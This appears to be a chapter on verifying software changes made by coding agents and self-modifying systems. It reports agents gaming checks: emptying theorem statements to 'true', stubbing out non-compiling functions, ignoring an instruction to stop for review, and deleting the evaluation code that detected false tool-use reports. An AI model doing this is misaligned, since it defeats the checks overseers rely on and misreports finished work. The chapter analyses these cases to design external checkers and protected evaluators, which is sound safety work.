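
### Checking a generated monitor

NASA's Copilot tools, which are unrelated to the coding assistants of the same name, generate run-time monitors in C from descriptions that engineers write in a small language. Each description defines a monitor as operations on streams of sensor values. The generated program runs once per time step and calls a function, known as a trigger, whenever a specified condition is true.

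The generator may contain errors. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, which uses translation validation to check each generated C program against its stream specification. The check relies on a bisimulation, in which every step of the program must match a step of the specification, and vice versa. Two states match if the values stored in the C program equal those of the streams. The program and the specification must also call the same triggers with the same values, for any sensor input.

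Scott and colleagues demonstrate this on a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings. It calls "heat on" when the average falls below 18 °C and "heat off" when it rises above 21 °C. The five stored values start at 19.5 °C, so a first reading of 38.2 °C raises the average to 23.2 °C and should trigger "heat off". The C program keeps the five values in an array and overwrites the oldest one at each step. Checking the starting values takes five small proofs, and checking an arbitrary step takes 44. Of the 44, ten compare stored values, 30 confirm that the program never reads or writes outside the array, and four concern the triggers. An automated solver handles them all.

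The project took just under a year, far less than a fully verified compiler usually takes, and it exposed several bugs in Copilot. Some made the C program use memory unsafely. Another made the generated code compute the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0, as the specification required. Testing could easily miss such an error, because a sensor value may rarely be exactly zero.

The proof has limits that matter to a certifier. CopilotVerifier checks the intermediate form that the Clang compiler produces from the C program with optimization turned off. A team that builds the final program with optimization, or with another compiler, has to trust that step separately. By default, the verifier also confirms only that both versions apply the same floating-point operations in the same order, not what those operations compute. It can therefore reject a correct program if the compiler has computed a constant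 in advance. The proof also doesn't cover the functions that respond to the triggers. For the vehicle, it would show that the monitor calls the braking function at the right moment, but not that the function works.

Monitors that passed this check have flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. They warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team also tested the monitors' running time and memory use, which the proof does not cover.

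CopilotVerifier also doesn't check whether the specification is good. It would accept this thermostat for the heated tank, even though the five-reading average would react late, as `smooth_reading()` did.

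## Keeping the guarantee when software changes an approved system

A run-time monitor protects a system only while the monitor, the backup and the equipment stay as they were when the certifier accepted them. The same limit applies to every proof, test and review in the safety case. The certifier approves one configuration, a particular program with its settings, built with particular tools and installed on particular equipment. A coding agent can change the program in minutes, but collecting all the evidence again could take months. Developers therefore need a reliable way to tell which of the old evidence is still valid.

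### Working out what a change affects

Engineers call this work change impact analysis. For the tank, it has four steps:

1. Compare the new configuration with the approved one, file by file, including settings, tools and equipment. The agent's own summary is not enough, because an agent that set out to speed up one routine may have edited another.
2. Follow the traceability links from each changed item to the requirements, code, proofs and tests connected to it.
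3. For each piece of evidence, decide whether anything it depends on has changed, directly or through another item.
4. Redo the evidence that no longer holds, then record and approve the new configuration.

The results differ a lot between changes that look equally small:

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new compiler version, same source code | Heating calculation, proofs and review of the source | Evidence about the compiler, timing measurements, tests of the finished program |
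| An agent rewrites `check_cycle()` to save processor time | Heating calculation, and the proof of R1 if it uses nothing from that function | Proof, tests and review of R2, the search for functions without a requirement, and everything about the machine code |
| A heater that warms the contents by 1.2 °C per second instead of 0.8 | Proofs that the code meets R1 and R2 | Heating calculation, measurements on the tank, and R2 itself |

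The last change touches no file, so a tool that only compares files would report nothing. Even if the stored heat stays at 3 °C, which someone would have to measure again, the new heater uses up the margin behind R2. In normal operation, with a reading every 0.5 seconds, the peak is still only 94.6 °C. But R2 allows the heater to stay on for up to 1.25 seconds without a new reading:

$$90 + 1 + (1.2 \times 1.25) + 3 = 95.5\ °\mathrm{C}$$

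The engineers would have to shorten the limit to about 0.83 seconds. The proof that the code meets the old R2 is still valid, but meeting it no longer keeps the tank safe.

Proofs are the easiest evidence to renew, because a computer can recheck all of them after every change and nobody has to judge which ones still hold. People have to judge which reviews, hazard analyses and measurements still hold and redo the rest, so a missing traceability link does the most harm to this evidence.

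### The missing engine data on the A400M

On 9 May 2015, an Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on a pre-delivery test flight, killing four of the six people aboard. The cause involved data rather than faulty code. The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* identifies the data as "torque calibration parameters", which differ for each engine.

Spain's military investigators finished their confidential report in 2017, and *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) describes extracts from it. A first attempt to install the engine software failed and wiped the data for three of the four engines, and the next upload did not restore it. The engine makers had warned Airbus and EASA in October 2014 that installation errors could lead to such a loss, and that technicians might get no warning before take-off. The investigators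 judged the response to the engine makers' warning insufficient.

The events in the air are less certain. According to Australian Aviation's *Investigators say engines stuck in ‘flight idle’ on crashed A400M*, the investigators found early on that the crew reduced power and that three engines then stayed at idle despite attempts to regain power. Hepher's unnamed sources say the engines had first stuck at maximum power, and that without the data the engines could deliver only full power or none.

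The 2014 warning was about human error during installation, but investigators classified the actual failure as technical. An analysis that starts from technicians' possible mistakes can miss a computer that fails by itself. It would have been safer to start from the dangerous state, an engine without its data, and check for it before every flight. The pilots had no such check. Hürriyet Daily News' *A400M probe focuses on impact of accidental data wipe* reports that the cockpit showed no alert on the ground and that the first warning would come at a height of 120 meters.

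DO-178C treats data files that affect a program's behavior as part of the configuration and requires developers to verify them. For example, if an installer loses the file that contains the tank's 90 °C threshold, the program might read the missing value as 0, and the heater would never turn on. It might instead read the value as the largest number the memory can hold, and the heater would never turn off. The controller should keep the heater off unless the file is present and matches the approved one.

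Airbus and the engine makers also disagreed about who should have installed the software and with which system. A change procedure has to settle both questions in advance. Ten days after the crash, Airbus told operators to check the engines' control units once, and added checks for every engine or control unit replacement.

### Moving a verified compiler to another proof system

CompCert4Lean is a much larger change, made almost entirely by software. Wang and colleagues moved the core of CompCert, with its correctness proof, from Rocq to Lean between 11 August and 24 September 2026. One expert directed coding agents working in parallel. The 149,038 lines of Rocq became 391,963 lines of Lean.

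The agents first translated the compiler's definitions and theorem statements and left most proofs open, rather than finishing one module at a time. Other agents compared the translation with the Rocq source, and the two groups repeated the review and repair until no critical findings remained. The project then froze the statements and started the large-scale proof work. The project accepted a proof only if the statement matched the frozen one exactly, the existing definitions were unchanged, the build succeeded, and the proof used no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

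The first audit showed why this order matters. The auditors found 1,091 statements that had been reduced to "true". They also found that the file meant to build the whole project imported none of the translated modules, so the build had compiled only that file. Even a complete build would have accepted the empty statements.

Over the project's eleven broad reviews, the number of units with a critical finding peaked at 104, out of about 166, and had fallen to one by the last review. When one unit changed, the project also discarded earlier reviews of units that depended on it, even if those units were unchanged. This is step 3 of the impact analysis, applied automatically.

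Even so, two errors survived until the proof work. In one, converting the number 1.0 from single to double precision and then to an integer gave 0. This made four theorems about such conversions false, and the agents proved them false before anyone changed the definition. Trying to prove a theorem can expose a wrong definition, but only if the theorem depends on the part that is wrong.

The reviews also departed from the plan. In the last review of the list of theorems to prove, 25 units had no accepted result. The expert ordered a limited repair and recheck, then waived two planned final checks. Wang and colleagues record these checks as waived rather than passed, so a certifier would at least know about the waiver, but would also want to know the reason for it.

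The agents proved all 4,908 recorded obligations. They completed 4,437 before the expert stopped the automatic process and the other 471 in guided sessions that each focused on one file. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages contained a technical proposal, and one of those proposals was mistaken. The expert suggested replacing the "true" statements with Lean's marker for "unproved", but the agent pointed out that the exact statements had to be restored first, with only their proofs missing.

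### What the theorem covers and what it leaves to audits and tests

The final theorem has the same form as CompCert's, but it refers to the Lean definitions of C and the x86-64 processor. Nobody has proved that these definitions are equivalent to the Rocq ones.

| Claim | Evidence after the move |
|---|---|
| The assembly program behaves only as the source allows | Machine-checked theorem |
| The Lean definitions of C and the processor match CompCert's | Audits of the source text |
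| The compiler's stages up to register allocation match the original's | Identical intermediate code after nine stages for all 18,807 programs compared with optimization on |
| Floating-point arithmetic matches the original's | Identical results in tests, but no theorem |
| The parser, assembler and linker work | Ordinary tests, which can't reveal errors that both compilers share |
| The new converter between the Lean core and the reused CompCert parts works | Use in every test compilation |

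Comparing the intermediate code is a stronger test than comparing the output of compiled programs. If an agent mistranslated an optimization so that it missed some opportunities, the compiled programs would still print the right answers, but the intermediate code would differ. Wang and colleagues tested the comparison by deliberately altering the Lean version. The comparison detected every altered stage they tried, although the subtlest alteration showed up in only 27 of 180 programs.

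These tests run the compiler, so they cannot detect a mistake in the Lean definition of C, which only the theorem uses. Suppose that definition wrongly classified a harmless operation as undefined. Every program that used the operation would then count as one that might go wrong, and the theorem would not cover it. The compiler would not change, so all the tests would still pass. Only someone who compared the two definitions could find the error.

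CompCert4Lean also changes what the certifier has to trust, replacing Rocq's checker and the OCaml compiler with Lean's proof checker, Lean's compiler and the new converter. An approval that relied on the Rocq version would therefore not carry over. The port produces only x86-64 code, so it could not replace CompCert in Framatome's ARM-based reactor controllers.

### An agent improves the compiler while the theorem stays fixed

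With the port finished, Wang and colleagues gave agents a budget of 24 active hours to make compiled programs faster. The agents could change the compiler and its proofs as they liked, provided that the end-to-end theorem and its assumptions stayed the same. Each of three models had one such campaign in Lean and one in Rocq. The table shows how much less time the compiled programs took than those from the original CompCert 3.17:

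| Model | 29 small programs: Rocq | 29 small programs: Lean | 10 larger workloads: Rocq | 10 larger workloads: Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3% | 11.7% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

GPT-6 Astra added three new optimizations in Lean, one of which swaps neighboring instructions that don't depend on each other. Suppose the program runs instruction A and then B, and another part of the program jumps directly to B. If the compiler puts B before A, that jump now also runs A, which it shouldn't. The agent avoided this by making a separate copy for the swapped pair and leaving the old entry to B in place. A test suite might contain no program where such a jump causes an error, but the proof has to cover every program.

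The theorem also held when agents ignored their instructions. DeepSeek's agents found records of earlier optimization work and continued, although the prompt told them to stop for review if that happened. The search may therefore not have been independent, which weakened the experiment but not the compiler's guarantee. When one of DeepSeek's intermediate versions tried to compile the database program SQLite, a validator inside the compiler rejected the result, so the compilation failed without producing wrong code.

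As with the original CompCert, the theorem does not cover timing. A new version of the compiler can make the program faster on average but slow down one path through it, so the tank's engineers would have to repeat their timing measurements with every new version.

Part of the 11.7% gain existed before the campaign began. Over all 39 workloads, programs compiled by the starting version already ran in 1.8% less time than those compiled by the original, and programs compiled by the final version ran in 10.5% less, so the agent contributed about 9%. The agent tuned its choices on the same programs the researchers measured, so other programs may gain less. The new compiler also takes about twice as long as the original to compile a program.

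The comparison between Lean and Rocq is weaker still. Each model had only one campaign in each environment, so luck in the search could explain part of the difference. For two of the models, some inputs also differed between the environments. GPT-6 Astra completed full builds of 106 variants in Lean and 40 in Rocq, so it had more chances to find a good one in Lean. Wang and colleagues can't separate the effect of the proof language from the effects of the project's layout or the agent's choices. The theorem still held after all six campaigns, which matters more to a certifier.

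### Changes that only tests guard

Most software has no such theorem, so developers judge a machine-made change by running the tests. In automated program repair, the purest example, a tool starts from a program that fails a test and searches for an edit that makes all the tests pass.

Suppose the tank's tests require the heater to be on at 20 and 89 °C and off at 90 and 91 °C. The code turns the heater off when `reading > 90`, so it fails the test at 90 °C. A repair tool could replace the condition with `reading == 90 || reading == 91`. All four tests would then pass, but the heater would stay on at 90.5 °C and at 100 °C. The repaired program is far more dangerous than the original, which wrongly left the heater on only at exactly 90 °C. An attempt to prove R1 for the repaired program would fail.

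Real tools have made similar mistakes. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined repairs that three early tools had reported as successes in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. The overwhelming majority were wrong and amounted to deleting part of the program's functionality. Language models write more sensible edits than those tools did, but if tests are the only check, a wrong edit that happens to pass them will still be accepted.

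The rewrite of Bun, Anthropic's software for running JavaScript applications, shows how large a change a very good test suite can support. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, his own account as the developer, Sumner (2026) describes using up to 64 Claude agents at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. When he asked the agents to get everything to compile, they began replacing functions that didn't compile with empty ones, and he had to tell the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

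On Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests that made about 1.4 million checks. All the tests passed on all six platforms, and nobody had skipped or deleted any. Sumner nevertheless lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version but failed in the new one. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different.

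In one, the original program added a file to a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks a condition. Zig always runs the expression inside. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the release build, so the debug build worked but the program users received never added the file. The same bug can occur in C, so evidence about one build does not carry over to another. If a tank controller reads its sensor inside an `assert`, and the release build switches assertions off, a controller that passed its laboratory tests as a debug build will never read the sensor in the plant.

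Another regression came from a placeholder the agents left in the code. They had set the size of a memory block to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right value. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. No test stored enough file names to reach the lower limit, but real projects did.

Relying on tests was reasonable for Bun. Nobody had a precise statement of everything Bun should do, so nobody could prove that the new version did it. The new version also fixed 128 bugs, and users can report a fault and install an update. A maker of brake controllers can't rely on the first 19 failures in the field to reveal faults, so it has to finish verification before release.

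The port also changed software that depends on Bun. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since 17 June 2026, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found Bun's version number 1.4.0 in his copy of Claude Code when the newest public release was still 1.3.14. An engineering team that had recorded only the model and its settings would have missed the change. If the team's argument relies on the tool, the recorded configuration has to include the tool's components.

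### When a change needs a new approval

The law also has to decide which changes an owner or manufacturer may make without going back to an authority. Four sets of rules give similar answers:

| Rules | What they cover | Changes that need a new assessment or approval | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Software updates for road vehicles | Updates that affect an approved system enough to require extending or renewing its approval | In force since 2021; the EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024 |
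| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), predetermined change control plans | Medical devices | Significant changes outside the plan the FDA authorized | In US law since December 2022; final guidance for AI-enabled devices since December 2024 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines and their safety components | Unplanned changes that create a hazard or raise a risk and call for new protective measures | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
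| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose | In force, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet |

Regulation 156, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), mainly covers the process of updating software. A carmaker needs a certified system for managing updates and must assess before each update whether it affects anything the authority approved. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The A400M lacked this protection when its first installation failed, though the regulation does not apply to aircraft.

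The FDA can authorize planned changes to a device when it authorizes the device. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely risks and benefits. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment.

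The Machinery Regulation is stricter about machine learning. If a safety function has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an independent body must take part in the assessment. The control system must also keep safety functions from changing beyond the limits the manufacturer set in its risk assessment. The wording leaves some doubt about whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network that engineers train once and then freeze. Under both EU laws, whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the duties of the original manufacturer or provider. A plant owner who lets an agent rewrite a safety function could therefore become legally responsible for the machine.

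The special rules for AI probably don't cover ordinary C code written by a language model, because the finished program doesn't learn or infer anything. The general rules on modifying machinery would apply to the tank instead, and the developers would have to show that the new code adds no risk.

An advance plan suits machine-made changes well if it gives an authority something specific to assess, unlike "Agents may improve the controller." For the tank, the plan could let agents rewrite the code as long as R1, R2 and R3 stay unchanged, every proof succeeds on a machine the agents can't modify, the slowest measured cycle stays under 1.25 seconds, and a person finds no function that lacks a requirement. A change to the heater, the threshold or the proof checker would fall outside the plan. None of the four sets of rules gives a machine-checked proof special standing, so the manufacturer would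 still have to persuade the authority that these conditions are enough.

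## Systems that rewrite their own code

In the cases so far, someone outside the system decided whether to accept a change. A system can also write a new version of its own code, evaluate it and switch to it without outside approval. If it can rewrite the evaluation code too, the checks protect the system only as long as every version keeps them.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical formula can refer to itself. The initial software has two parts. One deals with the outside world, perhaps not very well, and the other, the proof searcher, looks for better software. The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it uses without proof:

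| Subject of the axioms | Example for the tank |
|---|---|
| Hardware | What the processor does with a compare instruction |
| Initial software and memory contents | The code of the current controller and of the proof searcher |
| Environment | The heater warms the contents by at most 0.8 °C per second |
| Rewards and costs | The price of energy and a penalty for overheating |
| Overall goal, or utility function | The total expected reward over the machine's lifetime |

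There are also standard axioms for arithmetic and probability. The machine then works like this:

1. The searcher generates a candidate program and builds a proof about it step by step. Only six instructions can change the proof, and none of them can insert an invalid step.
2. A check tests whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem", which states that switching to the candidate at a certain time gives higher utility than carrying on with the current software.
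3. If it is, and that time has not yet passed, the machine runs the candidate, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

With $r(\tau)$ for the reward at time $\tau$ and $T$ for the end of the machine's life, the target theorem has the form

$$u(\text{switch at } t) > u(\text{carry on at } t), \qquad u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Before the machine adopts a rewrite, it must prove that switching is better than carrying on with its current code. Carrying on includes continuing the search, which might find a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting for a larger improvement is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls every rewrite globally optimal in this sense. *2006* (2007), an overview of the history of AI, extends the claim to rewrites that destroy the proof searcher.

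### What the optimality claim depends on

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. If they contradict each other, the searcher can prove a target theorem for every rewrite.

Consistent axioms can still be false. If the tank's owner fits the more powerful heater but the axiom still gives the old heating rate, the machine can produce a valid proof that a 1.2-second cycle is safe, even though that cycle could heat the real tank above 95 °C. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues more generally that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, and that even learning from past observations assumes a reliable memory.

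Higher expected utility is also not the same as safety. Suppose the utility function counts overheating as a loss of 1,000 points, and a rewrite saves energy worth 5 points but raises the probability of overheating by 0.1 percentage points. The expected change is

$$5 - 0.001 \times 1{,}000 = +4$$

The machine could adopt this rewrite, but a certifier would also want a proof that the new version keeps the contents at or below 95 °C.

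Finally, the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove will help. Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. But engineers often adopt improvements based on tests, without proof.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Suppose a controller may act only after proving in a formal system $T$ that the action is safe. It considers installing a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses $T$. It can't check in advance every action the successor might take, so it needs a general argument: the successor acts only when $T$ proves that the action is safe, and whatever $T$ proves is true, so the successor's actions are safe.

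Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pointed out in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) that the controller can't complete this argument. It would have to prove in $T$ that whatever $T$ proves is true, and Martin Löb's 1955 theorem rules this out.

Let $\Box\varphi$ mean "$T$ proves $\varphi$". For any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, Löb's theorem says:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

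As *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains, the theorem follows from self-referential sentences and three properties of proof:

- **Necessitation:** if $T$ proves a statement, $T$ also proves that it proves it.
- **Axiom K:** if $T$ proves "A implies B" and proves A, it proves B, and $T$ can prove this fact about itself.
- **Axiom 4:** $T$ proves that if it proves a statement, it also proves that it does.

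The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that means "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". Gödel's method guarantees that such a sentence exists.

| Step | $T$ proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$ | Construction of $\psi$ |
| 2 | $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box(\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$ | Step 1, necessitation and axiom K |
| 3 | $\Box\psi \rightarrow (\Box\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$ | Step 2 and axiom K |
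| 4 | $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\Box\psi$ | Axiom 4 |
| 5 | $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$ | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ | The theorem's assumption |
| 7 | $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$ | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 8 | $\psi$ | Steps 1 and 7 |
| 9 | $\Box\psi$ | Step 8 and necessitation |
| 10 | $\varphi$ | Steps 7 and 9 |

Suppose $T$ could prove, for every statement, that if the statement is provable in $T$, it is true. Then $T$ could prove this for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would also prove "0 = 1". So only an inconsistent system can prove that everything it proves is true.

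To trust its successor, the controller must prove $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(a) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(a)$ for every action $a$, which means that if $T$ proves $a$ safe, then $a$ is safe. But $T$ can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe, so the controller must still prove each action safe separately. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds that a machine can't even affirm that the reasoning it used before the change was sound.

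The successor may still be safe even though the controller can't prove it in this way. The obstacle is also consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem, which describes what follows once the machine has found a target theorem, while Löb's theorem limits which target theorems it can find. If a candidate is useful only because its own later proofs will be true, the machine may never be able to justify switching to it. Simpler rewrites may avoid the problem. For example, Schmidhuber expects an easy proof for a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines.

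### Ways around the obstacle and their costs

The simplest solution is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Engineers can add the axiom "whatever $T$ proves is true" to $T$, and a machine using this stronger system can then approve a successor that uses plain $T$. But every generation loses one such axiom, so a machine that starts with ten has none left after ten rewrites.

Another approach, parametric polymorphism, replaces the fixed number of layers with an unspecified one. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* says that a machine using this approach can always build another like itself. Some related designs keep their full strength but can postpone their goal forever. For example, each version of the tank's controller could leave the heater on because it has proved that the next version will turn it off.

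*Paradoxes of rational agency* considers letting the successor reason but not act, or limiting which parts of its own code the machine may rewrite. Either restriction removes some of the freedom that makes self-modification attractive, but this is a small loss for a safety controller.

*Löb-Safe Logics* instead presents two logics that avoid the obstacle. The ten steps above are valid in any logic that has all the principles they use, so any such Löb-safe logic must lack at least one of those principles, which also rules out some ordinary inferences.

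The machine could also accept probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) finds it plausible that a "heuristic estimator", which weighs arguments that fall short of proof, could trust itself, but later arguments can overturn its estimates. Demski says this line of theory is still far from yielding significant practical advice.

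### Why an external checker can still approve a change

The obstacle arises when a system has to verify its successor using only its own proofs. A certifier doesn't have to rely on those proofs alone. One commenter in *Seeking Collaborators*, an Alignment Forum discussion, prefers research that assumes a "fixed meta level", a part of the system that stays the same while the rest changes. For control software, that part can be a proof checker on a separate machine.

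Suppose the tank's controller proposes a new version of `limit_heater()`, together with a proof that it meets R1. The checker verifies each step of the proof, then accepts one statement about one program, that this version turns the heater off at every reading of 90 °C or more. This doesn't require a proof in $T$ that everything $T$ proves is true. The engineers decided to rely on $T$ when they accepted the checker into the trusted base. CompCert4Lean used a fixed check in the same way when agents rewrote parts of the compiler.

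The arrangement works only if every later change goes through the same checker. If an approved version could install further versions by itself, the engineers would need a proof covering everything those versions might accept, which would bring back the obstacle.

The old checker can also approve a new checker if it receives a proof that the new one accepts only statements the old one could accept. This proof compares two programs and doesn't have to show that the statements they accept are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't block it. A faster checker for the same logic could pass this test, but people would have to decide whether to trust a checker for a stronger logic, because it would accept statements the old one could not. People also have to keep control of the specification, because a program that can edit R1 can weaken it.

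### Accepting changes by measured performance

For most software, nobody can prove that a change is an improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an extra testing tool, which may help one coding agent and confuse another. They therefore evaluate changes with a benchmark score instead of a proof.

Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The model stays fixed, and the agents rewrite the Python program:

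1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring high scores and few existing offspring.
2. The parent examines logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a small set of coding tasks, then a larger one if it does well enough.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

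The table shows the results after 80 rounds:

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, real problems in Python projects | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, exercises in several programming languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The models are now several generations old, so the improvement is more informative than the scores. Much of the improvement came from better editing tools and from attempting a task several times, then choosing the best result. Versions of the system without the archive, or with an unchanging agent making all the modifications, did worse. The archive helped because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents. A safety project could explore this way too, as long as it installs only the versions that pass its full checks.

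The agents could not change the archive or the way the system chose parents. They ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive recorded every change. Other systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works. The running agent may therefore differ from the version that someone tested.

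An agent's benchmark score is also a poor guide to its potential for further improvement, as Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Their system therefore judges an agent by its descendants as a group.

### A better score after the error detection disappeared

Zhang and colleagues also used their system to reduce false reports of tool use by the model. One agent reached a perfect score after two modifications but still had the fault. It had removed the code that the evaluation used to detect false reports, despite instructions not to.

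A tank controller could do the same by ceasing to record temperatures above 95 °C. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened more often when the agents could see the checking functions. Hiding the checks helps, but the agent in this case succeeded without seeing them, because the checks relied on information that its own code produced. The tank's temperature record should therefore come from a sensor and a recorder that the controller can't modify.

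### How small errors accumulate

A score can also rise by chance. Suppose the current version solves 50% of all tasks and a candidate solves 48%. If each attempts 60 tasks and their results are independent, the candidate will score higher more than a third of the time, and a system that accepts every higher score will then replace the current version with a worse one.

A stricter test makes this rarer, but a self-modifying system runs the test again and again. If each test has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful change, the probability that 100 independent tests of harmful changes let at least one through is

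$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

| Harmful changes tested | Probability of accepting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

If one proposal in ten is harmful, about 1,000 proposals will include 100 harmful ones. An agent that makes a proposal every ten minutes would make that many in a week.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, address this with an error budget for the machine's whole life. Let $\delta$ be the highest acceptable probability of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement. The $k$-th test may then use only this share of it:

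$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \alpha_k = \delta$$

With a budget of 5%, the first test may have an error probability of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The total never exceeds 5%, however many tests the system runs. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it. The system therefore has to freeze the candidate before drawing fresh test data. It must also count failed and interrupted tests, and a restart must not reset the count.

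Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the budget record in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite. Changing that layer requires a separate argument.

Later improvements are harder to detect because later tests are allowed a lower error level. In one simple model with a small real improvement and at most 512 observations, the test detected the improvement 29% of the time at an error level of 5%. At the level allowed for the tenth test, it detected the improvement less than 5% of the time, and no test could have detected it more than 15% of the time.

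The experiments support careful testing more clearly than they support the budget. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 histories of 40 rounds each. When changes only had to pass a quick screening on eight tasks, 76.5% of the histories included an accepted change that was not an improvement. The budget let no such changes through but required about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each change also let none through, with slightly fewer evaluations than the budget. In further simulations, the budget reduced the share of histories with a wrong acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Almost all of the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and it also rejected some useful changes.

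### Whether statistical tests can protect a safety limit

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) sets a less strict goal. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that make the system unacceptably worse. In tests on question answering and programming, an average of 45.59% of the updates accepted by a rule that chose whichever version scored higher were not real improvements. TRUST reduced this to 2.78%. Its mathematical guarantee assumes a limit on how much reusing the same test tasks can inflate a candidate update's score.

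Limiting the share of bad updates suits a system whose worst failure is a wrong answer. For a brake controller, a 5% limit would still allow about five bad updates among 100 accepted, any of which could be dangerous.

TRUST can also tolerate a small loss in each update, because strict tests reject many useful changes. Small losses can add up, a problem known as "bio-creep", which Wu and colleagues discuss, citing research on updates to medical software. Suppose every change to the tank may raise the peak temperature by up to 0.1 °C. Starting from 94.4 °C, the seventh change can take the peak to 95.1 °C, even though every change passed its test. Engineers can prevent this by comparing every version with the fixed limit instead of the previous version.

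Even a perfect comparison of average scores can miss a rare disaster. Wu and colleagues say that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses. A change could make the tank heat faster on every test and also raise its failure rate from one in a billion hours to one in a million. Ruling out the higher rate would take about 3 million hours of failure-free testing for each new version. A self-modifying controller could still use statistical tests to decide whether a new version saves energy. For the 95 °C limit, it would need the external proof checker and the heating calculation, and it should not be able to edit either.
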